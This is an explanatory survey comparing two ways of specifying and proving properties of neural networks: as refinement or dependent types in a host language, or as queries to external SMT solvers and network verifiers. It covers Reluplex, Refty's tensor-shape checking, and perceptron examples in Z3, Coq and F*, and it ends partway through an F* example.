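# Specifying verified neural networks: properties as types in the host language or as queries to external provers

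## Neural networks, specifications, types and solvers

Neural network verification seeks mathematical proofs about what trained neural networks do. A network usually runs inside a larger program, where ordinary code prepares its inputs and acts on its outputs, so proving the whole program safe requires some guarantee about the network. Some researchers write this guarantee as a type in the host language, the language of the surrounding program, and check it with that language's own tools. Others write it as a query, a single low-level question to an external solver, and bring the answer back into the program afterwards.

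### Networks as functions

In proofs, a neural network is a function from lists of real numbers to lists of real numbers. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, builds these functions from two kinds of step. An affine step multiplies its inputs by constants and adds constants. An activation function then transforms the result nonlinearly. The book's smallest example takes one number x, computes 2x + 1, and returns max(0, 2x + 1).

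A feed-forward network stacks these steps in layers, with no loops. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give the rule for one layer:

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Here Vᵢ is the column of values at layer i, Wᵢ is a matrix of weights and Bᵢ is a column of constants called biases. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, acts on each entry separately. V₁ is the input, and the last layer, which usually has no ReLU, gives the output. Training sets the weights and biases, and a verifier then treats them as fixed numbers.

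A ReLU is either active, when its input is positive and it outputs that input unchanged, or inactive, when its input is negative and it outputs zero. Its graph is a straight line in each of these two phases, so the network consists of flat pieces, one for each combination of phases that some input can produce. In Katz and colleagues' running example, one hidden node receives x, another receives −x, and the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This network has only two flat pieces, and it returns its input for inputs between 0 and 1.

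Networks in use are much larger. *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning* (Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz, 2020) uses a textbook network that classifies 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. With one hidden layer of 128 nodes, it contains 784 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 10 + 10 = 101,770 constants. That is small for machine learning, and cars that steer by camera need far larger networks.

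### What one can require of a network

In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input. Such a proof needs a definition of the right answer, and as Albarghouthi points out, nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. People therefore settle for partial requirements. A behavioural specification is a statement about a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs, and it can be useful even if it leaves most of the network's task undescribed.

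Researchers have studied one such requirement, robustness, more than any other. Small changes to an input should not change the output much. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define it for a network f around a chosen input x̂:

∀x. ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

The bars denote distance, and ε and δ are small constants. Every input within ε of x̂ must give an output within δ of the output at x̂. For classifiers, people often require instead that every input within ε of x̂ get the same label as x̂. The property is local, since it concerns only inputs near x̂, but there are infinitely many of these, so no finite set of tests can establish it. It is also weak, because a network that gives every input the same label satisfies it.

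Other requirements come from the network's domain. The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers tried replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, from "strong left" to "clear of conflict", and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Property 3 of the benchmark requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

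Katz and colleagues express that sentence as numerical constraints. The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of dead ahead. Its heading differs from the aircraft's by at least 3.10 radians, nearly a full reversal. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Under those conditions, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five.

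Robustness and property 3 both have the form "P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x", where P is a precondition on the input and Q is a postcondition on the output. Many of the properties people prove about networks have this form. Global robustness does not fit it directly, because it compares any two nearby inputs and so involves two runs of the network. Katz and colleagues encoded it with two copies of the network side by side, and could prove it only for small networks.

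### Three grades of type

A type describes the values that an expression may have, and a compiler checks types before the program runs. Simple types sort values into broad kinds such as integer, string or matrix. If a network has the simple type "function from matrices to vectors", the compiler will accept a 30-by-30 image even when the network expects 28 by 28. *Refinement Types* (Jhala and Vazou, 2020) lists mismatched matrix dimensions among the errors that ordinary type systems miss, along with division by zero and out-of-range array indices.

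Richer types include the sizes of tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues describe a specification language with such types in *Vehicle*. In an example given by Cordeiro and colleagues, an image has the type `Tensor Rat [28, 28]` (a 28-by-28 array of rational numbers) and the digit classifier has the type `Image -> Tensor Rat [10]`. Types that mention values, such as the numbers 28 and 10, are called dependent types. Checking these sizes takes little more than comparing whole numbers and doesn't involve the network's weights, so two networks with the same layout have the same type even if they behave in opposite ways.

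The strongest grade carries logical conditions. Jhala and Vazou begin with the type of integers that are at least zero:

nat = int{v | 0 ≤ v}

The part in braces is the refinement, and v names the value it describes. Refinements can relate a function's output to its input. For example, if a function `inc` has the type x:nat → int{v | x < v}, its result is guaranteed to be larger than its argument. Refinements can also restrict what callers may pass. The type of a function that reads an array can require an index smaller than the array's length, and the checker then rejects any program that might break this requirement.

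Komendantskaya and colleagues observe that local robustness fits this notation as it stands. Suppose ŷ is the answer that the network should give near x̂. Then the requirement becomes a type for the network:

f : (x : ℝⁿ{‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε}) → (y : ℝ{y = ŷ})

The input refinement is the precondition P and the output refinement is the postcondition Q. To recover the version with δ, one first computes the output c at x̂, then uses ‖c − y‖ ≤ δ as the output refinement. In *Neural networks, secure by construction*, Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues built libraries on this idea for F* and Liquid Haskell, two functional languages with refinement types.

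When the condition is part of the input type, every caller must show that its input lies within ε of x̂, and camera input comes with no such guarantee. Either the program must measure the distance at run time, or the specification must move the condition into the output type, as an implication. This choice concerns the surrounding code more than the network, and it arises with any property of the form P implies Q.

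Types can also express logical conditions in full dependent type theory, the basis of the theorem provers Agda and Rocq. A type can state any theorem, and a program of that type is its proof. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the type checker then serves as the proof checker. Refinement types are somewhat less expressive but more automated, since the programmer writes the condition and a solver looks for the proof.

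### What an SMT solver does

The solver here is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which takes a formula with unknowns and looks for values that make it true. It returns "sat" and the values if it finds some, or "unsat" if none exist. Z3, CVC4 and Yices are examples.

Such a solver can prove that a property always holds by showing that it has no counterexample. Jhala and Vazou reduce refinement checking to claims of the form "p implies q", each of which is valid exactly when "p and not q" has no solution. One of their small programs takes a positive integer y, subtracts one, and passes the result to `inc`, which accepts only integers that are at least zero. The checker must establish that y > 0 implies y − 1 ≥ 0, so it sends the solver the formula "y > 0 and y − 1 < 0". No integer satisfies this formula, so the program passes. If y were a real number, the solver could return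 0.5 as a counterexample for the programmer to inspect.

The solver has two components. A Boolean engine handles the "and", "or" and "not" of the formula by choosing which parts to make true, and backtracks when a choice fails. A theory solver checks whether the chosen inequalities can hold together. For linear inequalities, the usual theory solver is the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm that is fast in practice as long as all the inequalities must hold at once. An "or" requires the Boolean engine to explore separate cases.

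Jhala and Vazou restrict refinements to a logic in which the solver can always reach an answer, so that a program's acceptance does not depend on one solver's heuristics. A ReLU network with fixed weights can be expressed in decidable logics of this kind, provided that distance is measured as the largest change in any one coordinate, which keeps the constraints linear. Euclidean distance would introduce squares. Decidability guarantees that the solver can eventually reach an answer, but it does not limit how long that takes.

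### Why ReLUs are hard, and how network verifiers cope

Each ReLU introduces a disjunction. Either its input is at least zero and the output equals the input, or its input is negative and the output is zero. A solver that cannot determine which phase applies has to consider both, so n undecided ReLUs produce up to 2ⁿ cases, each a linear problem. A layer of 64 undecided ReLUs produces up to 2⁶⁴ cases, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take some 585,000 years to check at a million cases a second.

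No encoding can be expected to remove the difficulty altogether, because Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed that any 3-SAT problem can be encoded as a question about such a network. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether yes-or-no variables can be set so that every clause in a list has at least one "yes" among its three options, each of which is a variable or its negation. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the network 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) outputs 1 if any of a clause's three options is 1, and 0 otherwise. The verification question is then whether the outputs of n such networks, one for each clause, can add up to n. A few extra ReLUs keep the real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1. Any method that answered every question about ReLU networks quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows a way to do that.

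In the same paper, Katz and colleagues compared their new solver, Reluplex, with general-purpose solvers as they stood in 2017. Eight simple test questions asked whether a given output of one of two ACAS Xu networks could reach a given value, and each solver had four hours. Z3 and CVC4 answered none, Yices and MathSAT two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, three. Reluplex answered all eight, and its slowest run took 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues attributed the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of slow exact arithmetic. The experiment was small and the solvers have changed since, so it is better evidence of why people built specialised tools than of what Z3 can do now.

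Reluplex is a network verifier, a solver built to prove or refute properties of trained networks. Network verifiers use bounds to avoid considering most ReLUs as two separate cases, active and inactive. From the range of the inputs, a verifier computes a range for each node. If a node's input can never be negative, its ReLU is always active, and if it can never be positive, the ReLU is always inactive. Either way, one linear equation replaces the two cases. In the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between 0 and 1, the input to one node lies between 0 and 1 and the input to the other between −1 and 0, so neither ReLU needs to be split into cases. If x ranges from −1 to 1 instead, the bounds leave both ReLUs undecided.

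The verifier branches only where bounds fail to settle a ReLU. Reluplex delays branching further. It represents each ReLU by two variables, the value before and the value after, and allows them to violate the ReLU function temporarily while the simplex method searches. It then repairs the violation, and splits a ReLU into its two phases only after five repairs to the same pair. Every split narrows some ranges, which settles more ReLUs. Katz and colleagues report that after they had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often fixed all the others.

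This was enough for property 3, which Reluplex proved for all 42 networks it applies to, in just under eight hours in total and with 52,080 splits, or about 1,240 per network. By comparison, a crude count for 300 ReLUs gives 2³⁰⁰ cases, roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) classes Reluplex as a form of branch-and-bound, which splits a problem into parts and discards those that bounds rule out. The paper notes that the search still runs through every combination of phases in the worst case.

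Some of the other ACAS Xu runs came closer to that worst case. Reluplex timed out on property 7, which was checked on a single network and covers nearly every position and speed that the network can meet. The size of the input region also affects solving time on the same network. At one test point, proving robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for a radius of 0.1. The size of the largest network a tool can verify therefore means little unless the property is also given.

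Another family of verifiers is faster but less precise. They push a whole region of inputs through the network at once, using boxes or other simple shapes that enclose the true set of values. If the enclosing shape satisfies the postcondition, the property holds. Otherwise the tool has failed to prove the property, which may still be true. According to Daggitt and colleagues, specialised solvers of both kinds, taken together, can handle networks of up to millions of neurons, while the record for proofs carried out entirely inside a theorem prover is a few hundred.

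### Where the choice lies

Checking a refinement type also relies on a solver. When F* or Liquid Haskell checks a robustness type, an SMT solver runs the same search for an input that satisfies P and violates Q. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of several of the tools, regard a single dependently typed language for networks, training and proofs as the ideal. For the near term, they think it more realistic to connect existing tools through precisely specified interfaces. Neither plan settles which work belongs in the host language and which in the external prover. The existing systems can be compared on four points.

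Approaches differ in where they represent the network. Some define it in the host language, with every weight visible to the checker as a constant. Anything provable about functions in that language is then, in principle, provable about the network. However, even a small digit classifier has 101,770 constants, which must all pass through tools designed for handwritten code. Other approaches keep the network in a file, usually in ONNX format, and declare only its type in the host language. The prover then has far less data to process, but something must ensure that the file is still the one the solver examined, since retraining changes it.

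A refinement type checker derives the query from the types, and the programmer never sees it. A person can instead write the query by hand in a solver's own format, which is tedious and error-prone. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example in VNN-LIB, the common format for such queries, where the one-line robustness formula takes a couple of thousand lines for a single image. A compiler can also produce the query from a readable specification, but then the proof depends on the compiler being correct.

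The choice of solver has the most direct effect on how large a network can be verified. General SMT solvers support many kinds of data and are easy to call from a type checker, but they have no special treatment of ReLUs. Network verifiers do, but they support little else. In a theorem prover, a person may build the proof with the prover's help and use no outside solver.

Finally, the answer can take several forms in the program. It may be a successful type check, a proof that the host language has verified step by step, or a proof certificate, which is a record of the solver's reasoning that a smaller program can check. It may also be an assumption, which has the right type but no proof. Vehicle's link to Agda uses an assumption. Agda represents the network as a postulate, a name with a type and no definition, and Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Agda must rely on Vehicle's report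 that the network meets the specification.

That form largely determines the trusted base, which is all the software that must be correct for a proof to establish its stated property. A "sat" answer adds little to it, because anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it. Running the network cannot confirm an "unsat" answer, which covers infinitely many inputs, so without a certificate the solver and every translation step before it join the trusted base. The same holds for refinement types, since a type checker that relies on Z3 is only as reliable as Z3. Solver errors are a practical concern. Reluplex computes in floating point for speed, and Katz and colleagues state that its safeguards against rounding error increase confidence in its results but do not guarantee soundness.

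## Tensor shapes: the part of a specification that types hold cheaply

The shape of a tensor is the list of its dimension sizes. For example, a batch of 16 greyscale digit images, each 28 by 28 pixels, has the shape [16, 1, 28, 28], where the 1 is the single colour channel. Each operation in a network accepts only certain shapes, and programmers often get them wrong. *Refty* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies of such errors. In one, incompatible shapes caused 24 of 175 bugs in programs that use TensorFlow, a framework for building networks. In the other, mismatched tensors caused about 57 of 668 deep-learning failures on an internal Microsoft platform. Python does not check shapes before a program runs, so a mistake may crash a job partway through, or go unnoticed and produce wrong results.

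Refty, a tool by Gao and colleagues, checks for these mistakes before the job starts. It has refinement types for more than 70 tensor operators, such as matrix multiplication, and covers both TensorFlow and PyTorch.

### A type for one operator

Matrix multiplication takes two matrices, x₁ and x₂, and returns a third, y. In slightly simplified notation, its type is:

x₁ : tensor{order(x₁) = 2}
→ x₂ : tensor{order(x₂) = 2 ∧ rows(x₂) = columns(x₁)}
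→ y : tensor{rows(y) = rows(x₁) ∧ columns(y) = columns(x₂)}

A tensor's order is its number of dimensions. The full type also requires positive sizes and matching element types. The refinements on x₁ and x₂ restrict what a caller may pass, and the refinement on y determines the shape that the next operator receives.

Convolution needs more conditions. It slides a small window, the kernel, over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The programmer chooses the kernel's size and several other settings, called hyperparameters, which training does not change. The output height is

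H_out = ⌊(H_in + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1) / s⌋ + 1

where k is the kernel height, s the stride (the step between positions), p the padding added at each edge and d the dilation (the spacing between kernel rows). With no padding and a stride and dilation of 1, a 3-by-3 kernel turns 28 rows into 26. A 15-by-15 kernel on a 7-by-7 image would give a height of −7, which violates the condition that every output size be positive.

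The type also requires the stride to be no larger than the kernel, since a larger stride skips some of the input. Refty therefore reports errors in some models that can still run.

### From operators to a whole model

Refty treats a model as a graph whose nodes are operators and whose edges carry tensors. It goes through the operators in execution order, adding each one's conditions to a list, along with equations that set its inputs equal to the outputs of the operators before it. It then adds the permitted hyperparameter values and passes the list to the SMT solver Z3.

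A sample model in the paper shows why the conditions have to be collected across operators. It applies 16 3-by-3 convolution kernels, averages each 2-by-2 block, flattens the result, and feeds it to a linear layer with 2,704 inputs. For a 28-by-28 image, the height and width shrink from 28 to 26 and then to 13, and 16 × 13 × 13 = 2,704. The programmer has to work out this number by hand. With 5-by-5 kernels, the height and width become 24 and then 12, so the flattened tensor has 2,304 entries and the linear layer fails, even though its own code is unchanged.

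Refty checks whether any shapes satisfy all the conditions for a given choice of hyperparameters, so the solver's "sat" means the model is valid and "unsat" means it contains a type error. These meanings are reversed in a robustness check. The usual refinement check would require the conditions to hold for every permitted choice, so one bad choice would make it fail. Gao and colleagues dropped this requirement so that Refty could identify each bad choice separately.

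After an "unsat" answer, Z3 can return an unsatisfiable core, a small set of conditions that already contradict one another. Suppose that the first layer of a digit classifier has a weight matrix W of shape [784, 128], and the programmer passes it an image x of shape [28, 28]. The matrix multiplication type then gives these conditions:

| Condition | With the sizes filled in | Result |
|---|---|---|
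| order(x) = 2 | 2 = 2 | holds |
| order(W) = 2 | 2 = 2 | holds |
| rows(W) = columns(x) | 784 = 28 | fails |

The core consists of the failed condition and the two facts that conflict with it, columns(x) = 28 and rows(W) = 784. It points to this layer and to the missing step, flattening the image. After a reshape to [1, 784], the condition becomes 784 = 784 and the output has shape [1, 128].

If the layer had expected inputs of length 28, the unflattened image would have passed the shape check, and the program would have treated each row as a separate input. An image turned on its side would also pass, since its shape is still [28, 28].

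### How well Refty finds invalid models

Gao and colleagues ran each training program on one batch of data to determine which configurations were valid. They added assertions to catch errors that do not cause a crash, and counted a configuration as invalid if the program stopped with an error. They then compared these results with Refty's.

They first tested five operators individually, with 2,272 configurations in each framework, and then five complete models. AlexNet, VGG-16 and Inception-V3 classify images, and the two Seq2Seq models turn one sequence into another.

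| Model | Conditions | Set-up time | Solving time | Invalid in PyTorch | Invalid in TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 183 | 0.5 s | 0.029 s | 200 of 512 | 200 of 512 |
| VGG-16 | 345 | 0.67 s | 0.045 s | 200 of 512 | 320 of 512 |
| Inception-V3 | 1,788 | 3.17 s | 0.18 s | 197 of 256 | 57 of 256 |
| Seq2Seq (LSTM) | 28 | 0.11 s | 0.013 s | 240 of 256 | 240 of 256 |
| Seq2Seq (GRU) | 28 | 0.11 s | 0.013 s | 240 of 256 | 240 of 256 |

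Refty found every invalid configuration and raised no false alarms, in both the operator tests and the model tests. However, the configurations are not independent. All 512 for AlexNet vary only the batch size and the kernel sizes and strides of two operators, so many of them test the same few conditions. The same team also wrote both the types and the assertions. These results are strong evidence that the types are right for the operators and settings tested, but weaker evidence for the rest of the 70 operators.

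Gao and colleagues also compared Refty with Pythia, an earlier shape checker for TensorFlow. On 270 configurations of one digit-classification program, Refty found all 270 errors and Pythia found 33. Pythia missed 153 cases in which a convolution produced an impossible size and 84 in which the numbers of channels did not match. Every configuration was invalid, so neither tool could raise a false alarm in this test.

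The largest speed test covered 13,122 valid configurations of Inception-V3. Refty checked them in 2,365 seconds on one processor thread and in about 200 seconds on twelve. Running one batch takes six to seven seconds, so running one for every configuration would take about a day.

### Why the weights do not matter

For most operators, the shape of the output depends only on the shapes of the inputs and on the hyperparameters. The weight matrix in the example appears in the shape conditions only as the pair [784, 128]. Its 100,352 entries don't appear, so retraining the network doesn't change the conditions. If the hidden layer of the digit classifier grows from 128 nodes to 1,280, the network's constants increase from 101,770 to 1,017,610, but the number of shape conditions stays the same, with 1,280 in place of 128.

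Shape conditions also need no quantifier over inputs. All the images that a robustness property covers have the same shape, so a single calculation checks the shape condition for all of them.

A ReLU's output must have the same shape as its input, which is one equation for a layer of any width. A behavioural proof also depends on the weights, which determine which ReLUs the solver has to split into cases. Z3 solved the 1,788 shape conditions for Inception-V3 in 0.18 seconds, while Reluplex took nearly eight hours to prove property 3. The machines and problems differ, but the gap is far too large for those differences to explain.

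Gao and colleagues note that users of the robustness libraries by Kokke and colleagues have to shrink their tensors and models by hand to keep verification tractable.

A type can also specify a network's shape when the weights are hidden. According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), the code that *Vehicle*'s compiler generates for the theorem prover Rocq omits the weights but includes the input and output dimensions in the network's type.

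The output shape of some operators can't be computed from input shapes alone. For example, if an operation keeps only the positive entries of a tensor, the length of its output depends on how many entries are positive.

### When the sizes are still unknown

Refty works with lists of concrete hyperparameter values. Checking is harder when a function must work for every size. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (Suwa and Igarashi, 2026) gives an example that stacks a matrix with m rows, one with k rows, and the first matrix again. It then multiplies the result by a matrix with k + 2m columns, so the checker must establish that m + k + m = k + 2m.

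In Idris, a language with dependent types, the programmer may have to prove this equation as a lemma. A refinement type checker such as GraTen sends it to an SMT solver instead. Suwa and Igarashi suspect that neither method suits everyday development, because small changes to a program can break the proofs or make the solver much slower. Broadcasting, in which a framework repeats data to make tensor shapes fit, adds to the difficulty. For example, it allows tensors of shapes [5, 3, 1, 10] and [3, 4, 10] to be added, giving a tensor of shape [5, 3, 4, 10].

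Their alternative is to do the arithmetic during compilation, once the sizes are known. With k = 1 and m = 2, both sides of the equation equal 5 and compilation continues, whereas a mismatch would stop it. They proved for their core language that any program generated this way has no shape mismatches, but they have not yet extended the proof to the more convenient language that programmers would use. The guarantee covers only the sizes supplied, so a library that must work for all sizes still needs a proof.

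Suwa and Igarashi ported ten example programs, including a small GPT, to test the method. Their prototype inferred 429 of the 475 size arguments that the programs left implicit. A digit classifier needed only three annotations beyond the original code.

Pyrefly, a type checker for Python, tests whether two shape formulas are equal by simplifying both and checking that the results are identical, as they are for m + k + m and k + 2m. Pyrefly's *Talk: Tensor Shapes in the Type System* (2026) explains that its developers deliberately left out a solver, and does not claim that the method can settle every equation. One known gap is that programmers cannot yet declare that H divides D, which must be true for the parts to add up to D when a model splits a dimension of size D into H equal parts.

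For operators whose shape rules are too complicated for an ordinary type, Pyrefly uses short functions written in a small subset of Python. Each function takes the input shapes and returns the output shape without reading the tensors' data. PyTorch's compiler uses the same idea.

A smaller tool, *jaxtyc*, available on PyPI, runs shape calculations for JAX, another framework, after replacing each named dimension with a different prime number of at least 101. Two products of dimensions can then match only if they have the same factors. Sums can still match by accident, since 101 + 109 = 103 + 107, so a pass is very good evidence of correctness but not a proof.

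### What programmers use

Static shape checking is now available for mainstream Python, but it is not yet routine. According to the 2026 talk, the standard practice is to write each tensor's shape in a comment, and jaxtyping, which checks annotated shapes at run time, is probably the most popular tool of its kind. Pyrefly's developers tested their checker on nanoGPT, a small teaching implementation of a language model, and on a range of other open-source models, and report that most caused no problems.

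Pyrefly's *Tensor Shapes* lists support for NumPy, JAX and PyTorch but still marks the feature as experimental. Users have to install extra packages and turn on shape errors, which Pyrefly does not show in its default mode. Python also raises an error if it evaluates an annotation such as N * 2, so Pyrefly's *Tensor Shapes Reference* tells programmers to wrap the N. PyTorch encourages its contributors to use Pyrefly, but for ordinary type checking.

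All these checkers depend on shape rules that match the framework. People write most of these rules by hand and can easily make mistakes. For example, the matrix multiplication formula in the Refty paper gives the output y as many columns as x₂ has rows, although the accompanying text correctly gives it as many columns as x₂. A framework can also be inconsistent with itself. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) describes a PyTorch bug in EmbeddingBag, an operator that looks up vectors and combines them. The Python interface allows a certain argument only with one-dimensional input, but the underlying C++ code did not enforce this.

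## Robustness as a refinement type in F* and Liquid Haskell

Unlike a shape type, a type that describes a network's behaviour depends on the weights, so the checker needs access to the network. In *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)*, Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues (2019) tried three ways of providing that access on the same tiny network. They wanted a method for master's students in AI and robotics, so they also considered how much a Python programmer would have to learn.

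### One perceptron, three tools

The network is a perceptron, a single neuron with a threshold. It takes two numbers, A and B, computes a weighted sum, and outputs 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. It is supposed to learn the logical "and", which gives 1 for the inputs (1, 1) and 0 for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Training in Python produced these weights:

sum = −0.18375655 + 0.19388244 A + 0.19471828 B

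The property to prove is that the perceptron outputs 1 whenever both inputs are above 0.7. The threshold is 0.7 rather than 1 to allow for an attacker disturbing the inputs.

The students' easiest option is to call Z3 from Python. The program restricts A and B to values between 0.7 and 1.5 that belong to a finite list, which Komendantskaya and colleagues call a ladder. Z3 returns one pair that meets these conditions, Python runs the perceptron on it, and the program excludes that pair and queries Z3 again. The formulas contain no weights, so Z3 only lists test points. To verify the whole region, someone has to prove on paper that no bad input lies between those points.

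The printed code shows how easily that proof could go wrong. The sampled values run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, although the region extends to 1.5. Only six values per input meet both conditions, which gives 36 pairs. The square they span covers about a tenth of the region's area and leaves out (1, 1) itself. The sample happens to be enough for this perceptron because both weights are positive, so the sum is smallest at (0.7, 0.7), which is one of the 36 pairs. This argument does not work for a network with hidden nodes and weights of both signs.

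Converting numbers between Z3 and Python also caused trouble, because Z3 computes with exact numbers and Python with floating-point ones. With the output set to 10 decimal places instead of 20, Z3 returned "0.9500000000?", where the question mark means the number was cut short, and Python could not read the result as a number.

A Python program can copy a network's weights into a formula and use Z3 to check every real input at once, so Komendantskaya and colleagues go too far when they conclude that Python with Z3 will always be limited to generating data and testing it. Wen Kokke's library sapphire translates TensorFlow models this way, according to Ecosyste.ms' *sapphire* page, and *Lantern*, from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, encodes certain PyTorch networks for Z3. However, Python has no type checker that could confirm that the formula and the network agree,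 so the translation becomes part of the trusted base.

The second tool was the theorem prover Coq, since renamed Rocq. The network is an object in the prover's own language. Its type, `Neuron`, is a record with fields for the weights, the bias and the outputs so far, and conditions on them, such as that the bias is positive and each weight lies between −1 and 1. Constructing a `Neuron` requires proving these conditions. The numbers are rational because real numbers are awkward to use in Coq, so the trained perceptron became one with two weights of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.2.

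Coq handled a general property well. Komendantskaya and colleagues proved in a few lines that the next output of any perceptron of type `Neuron` is 0 or 1, whatever its inputs. The proof checks the two branches of the definition.

They had less success with the particular perceptron. When they tried to compute its output at (1, 1), Coq printed a few hundred lines of partly evaluated definitions, and they judged a direct proof that the output is 1 to be infeasible. They blame the way Coq evaluates functions, but their code suggests a simpler cause. It introduces the perceptron as a lemma and closes it with the keyword `Qed`, which makes the definition opaque. Coq can then use the perceptron's type but will not unfold its weights, and the printed output is stuck at the name `Perceptron`. An ordinary definition would probably have let the calculation finish, so this failure is weak evidence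 against Coq, which other researchers have used to verify much larger networks.

The third tool was F*, a functional language from Microsoft that combines dependent types with Z3. The definition of a neuron looks much the same as in Coq, but it uses real numbers, which F* passes to Z3's solver for linear arithmetic. The weights become 0.194 and 0.195 and the threshold 0.184. The property is then a single assertion:

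∀m, n. (m ≥ 0.7 ∧ n ≥ 0.7) ⇒ nextoutput perceptron [m; n] = 1

Komendantskaya and colleagues report that F* proved the assertion automatically. The assertion needs no ladder or paper proof, and it puts no upper limit on the inputs. It refers directly to the perceptron defined in the same file, so if someone changes the weights, F* checks the new ones.

F* also had limitations. In a May 2019 talk, *Verification of Neural Networks for the masses*, Komendantskaya showed a similar assertion with 0.5 in place of 0.7, which also passed. But F* rejected a lemma stating only that the output at (1, 1) is 1, giving a type error, even though the lemma is a special case of the assertion. Komendantskaya attributed this to the difficulty of mixing the solver's results with other kinds of proposition.

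### What the proved property allows

The printed weights make it possible to check by hand what the perceptron does, a calculation that the 2019 paper does not include. At the lowest corner of the region, the sum is

−0.18376 + 0.7 × 0.19388 + 0.7 × 0.19472 = +0.088

Larger inputs only increase it, so the property holds. At (1, 0), the sum is

−0.18376 + 0.19388 = +0.010

This is also above zero, so the perceptron outputs 1 where "and" requires 0. The same happens at (0, 1), where the sum is +0.011. It outputs 0 only at (0, 0), so it computes "or" on the four rows of the truth table.

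The mistake occurs both with and without rounding. In the Coq version, the input (1, 0) gives 0.2, which equals the threshold. In the F* version, it gives 0.194, which is above the threshold of 0.184.

The F* proof is still correct, but its assertion covers only the neighbourhood of one row of the truth table. A perceptron that always outputs 1 would also satisfy it. Running the network on all four rows would have revealed the problem without a proof.

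The assertion also rejects some perceptrons that compute "and" correctly. Komendantskaya and colleagues give −0.9 + 0.5A + 0.5B as an example of a suitable solution, and it is correct on all four rows of the truth table. At (0.7, 0.7) its sum is −0.2, so it outputs 0 and fails the property that the "or" perceptron passes.

Adding the other three rows with the same tolerance of 0.3 would have produced a specification that no perceptron can satisfy. Suppose each input may differ from 0 or 1 by up to ε. Two inputs near 1 can add up to as little as 2 − 2ε, and one input near 1 with one near 0 can add up to as much as 1 + 2ε. A perceptron with equal weights can separate the two cases only if 1 + 2ε is less than 2 − 2ε, so ε must be below 0.25. Unequal weights don't raise this limit, because a perceptron that gives 0 at both (1 + ε, ε) and (ε, 1 + ε), as required, also gives 0 at the point halfway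 between them. When ε is 0.25 or more, that point lies in the region that must give 1.

### Networks as values in StarChild and Lazuli

Kokke and colleagues' two libraries, StarChild for F* and Lazuli for Liquid Haskell, work with whole networks and state conditions for all four rows. Lazuli's documentation, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, uses nearly the same example as StarChild.

In both libraries, a network is a value that can be passed to functions. A layer is a record with a matrix of weights, a list of biases and the name of an activation function. The layer in the example has the F* type `layer 2 1`, for two inputs and one output, and the network built from it has the type `network 2 1 1`, where the last number is the number of layers. These are shape types like those that Refty checks. A general function, `run_network` in F* and `runNetwork` in Haskell, computes the output of any such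 network for a given input vector.

The example network has two weights of 17,561.5, a bias of −25,993.1 and a sigmoid activation. Lazuli uses these decimals, while StarChild writes them as fractions, 228,300/13 and −337,910/13. The record type from 2019 would reject this network because it limits weights to between −1 and 1.

Only the ratio of the bias to the weights affects where the sum changes sign. With equal weights w and a bias b, the sum reaches zero when A + B = −b/w, and "and" requires this switching point to be above 1 and at most 2. The three perceptrons compare as follows:

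| Perceptron | Switching point, A + B | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the 2019 paper | about 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.9 + 0.5A + 0.5B | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| StarChild and Lazuli example | about 1.48 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both libraries first check the four rows exactly. They then define inputs close to 1 as "truthy" and inputs close to 0 as "falsy", and state one condition for each combination. Two truthy inputs must give 1, and the other three combinations must give 0. StarChild allows each input to differ by 0.24, just under the limit of 0.25, and Lazuli allows 0.1. The perceptron from 2019 would fail this set of conditions even with a tolerance of zero.

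The large weights make the change from 0 to 1 very abrupt. When A + B rises by 0.001, the weighted sum rises by about 17.6, enough to take a sigmoid from almost 0 to almost 1.

### From a type to a formula

*StarChild* states its conditions as assertions, but F* can also express them as function types. The slides for the 2020 talk by Komendantskaya and colleagues do this for the perceptron −0.9 + 0.5A + 0.5B, with a tolerance of 0.1. In slightly simplified notation:

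verify : (x₁ : ℝ{truthy x₁}) → (x₂ : ℝ{truthy x₂}) → (y : vector{y = [1]})
verify x₁ x₂ = run model [x₁; x₂]

The first line is the specification, and the second is ordinary code that runs the network. Checking the code against the specification takes several steps.

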